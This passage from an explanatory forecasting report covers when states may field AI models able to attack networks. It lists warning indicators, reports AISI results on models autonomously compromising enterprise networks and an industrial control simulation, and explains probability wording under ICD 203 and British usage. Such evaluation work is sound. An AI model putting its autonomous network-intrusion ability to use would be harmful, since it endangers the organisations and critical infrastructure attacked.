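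| Industrial systems test | An open-weight model completes AISI's industrial control simulation | AISI | Raise the threat forecast for power plants and factories |
| Hiring and buying | A cyber agency seeks staff to run large models on closed networks, or buys 16 or more advanced chips | Job notices and tenders | Use the short fielding time for that state |
| Sudden secrecy | A developer omits its usual technical report for two leading models in a row | Company websites and research papers | Allow for stronger unreleased models |

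The industrial test measures a different danger from the office-network tests. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview failed the industrial test in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence that such equipment is hard for AI to attack.

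An open-weight model can also be expected to reach the Zero Energy threshold roughly between January and April 2027. This estimate assumes a lag of four to seven months behind GPT-6 Astra, which can solve the test and began reaching customers in September 2026. AISI warns that its measured lag may not apply to sudden jumps, and this appears to be one, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test every time.

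### Putting the forecast into words

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns a probability range to each phrase expressing likelihood, such as "very likely". British analysts use a similar yardstick, which the NCSC applies in its assessments of AI and hacking.

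| US wording | US range | Nearest British wording | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

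A 40% chance is "unlikely" in US usage but a "realistic possibility" in British usage, so allies who share a forecast should include the number. Even with a precise probability phrase, a forecast can't be scored if the event is vague. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors. To score that, someone would need to specify which measure of speed must rise, by how much and by when.

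The American directive separates confidence from probability. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% forecast based on a single doubtful source. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "very likely".

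For the state in the worked example, an analyst could write: "It is likely (59%) that the state will have fielded an open-weight model at the strict threshold by the end of June 2028. We have low confidence in this judgement because few public cases show how long hacking units take to field new models."
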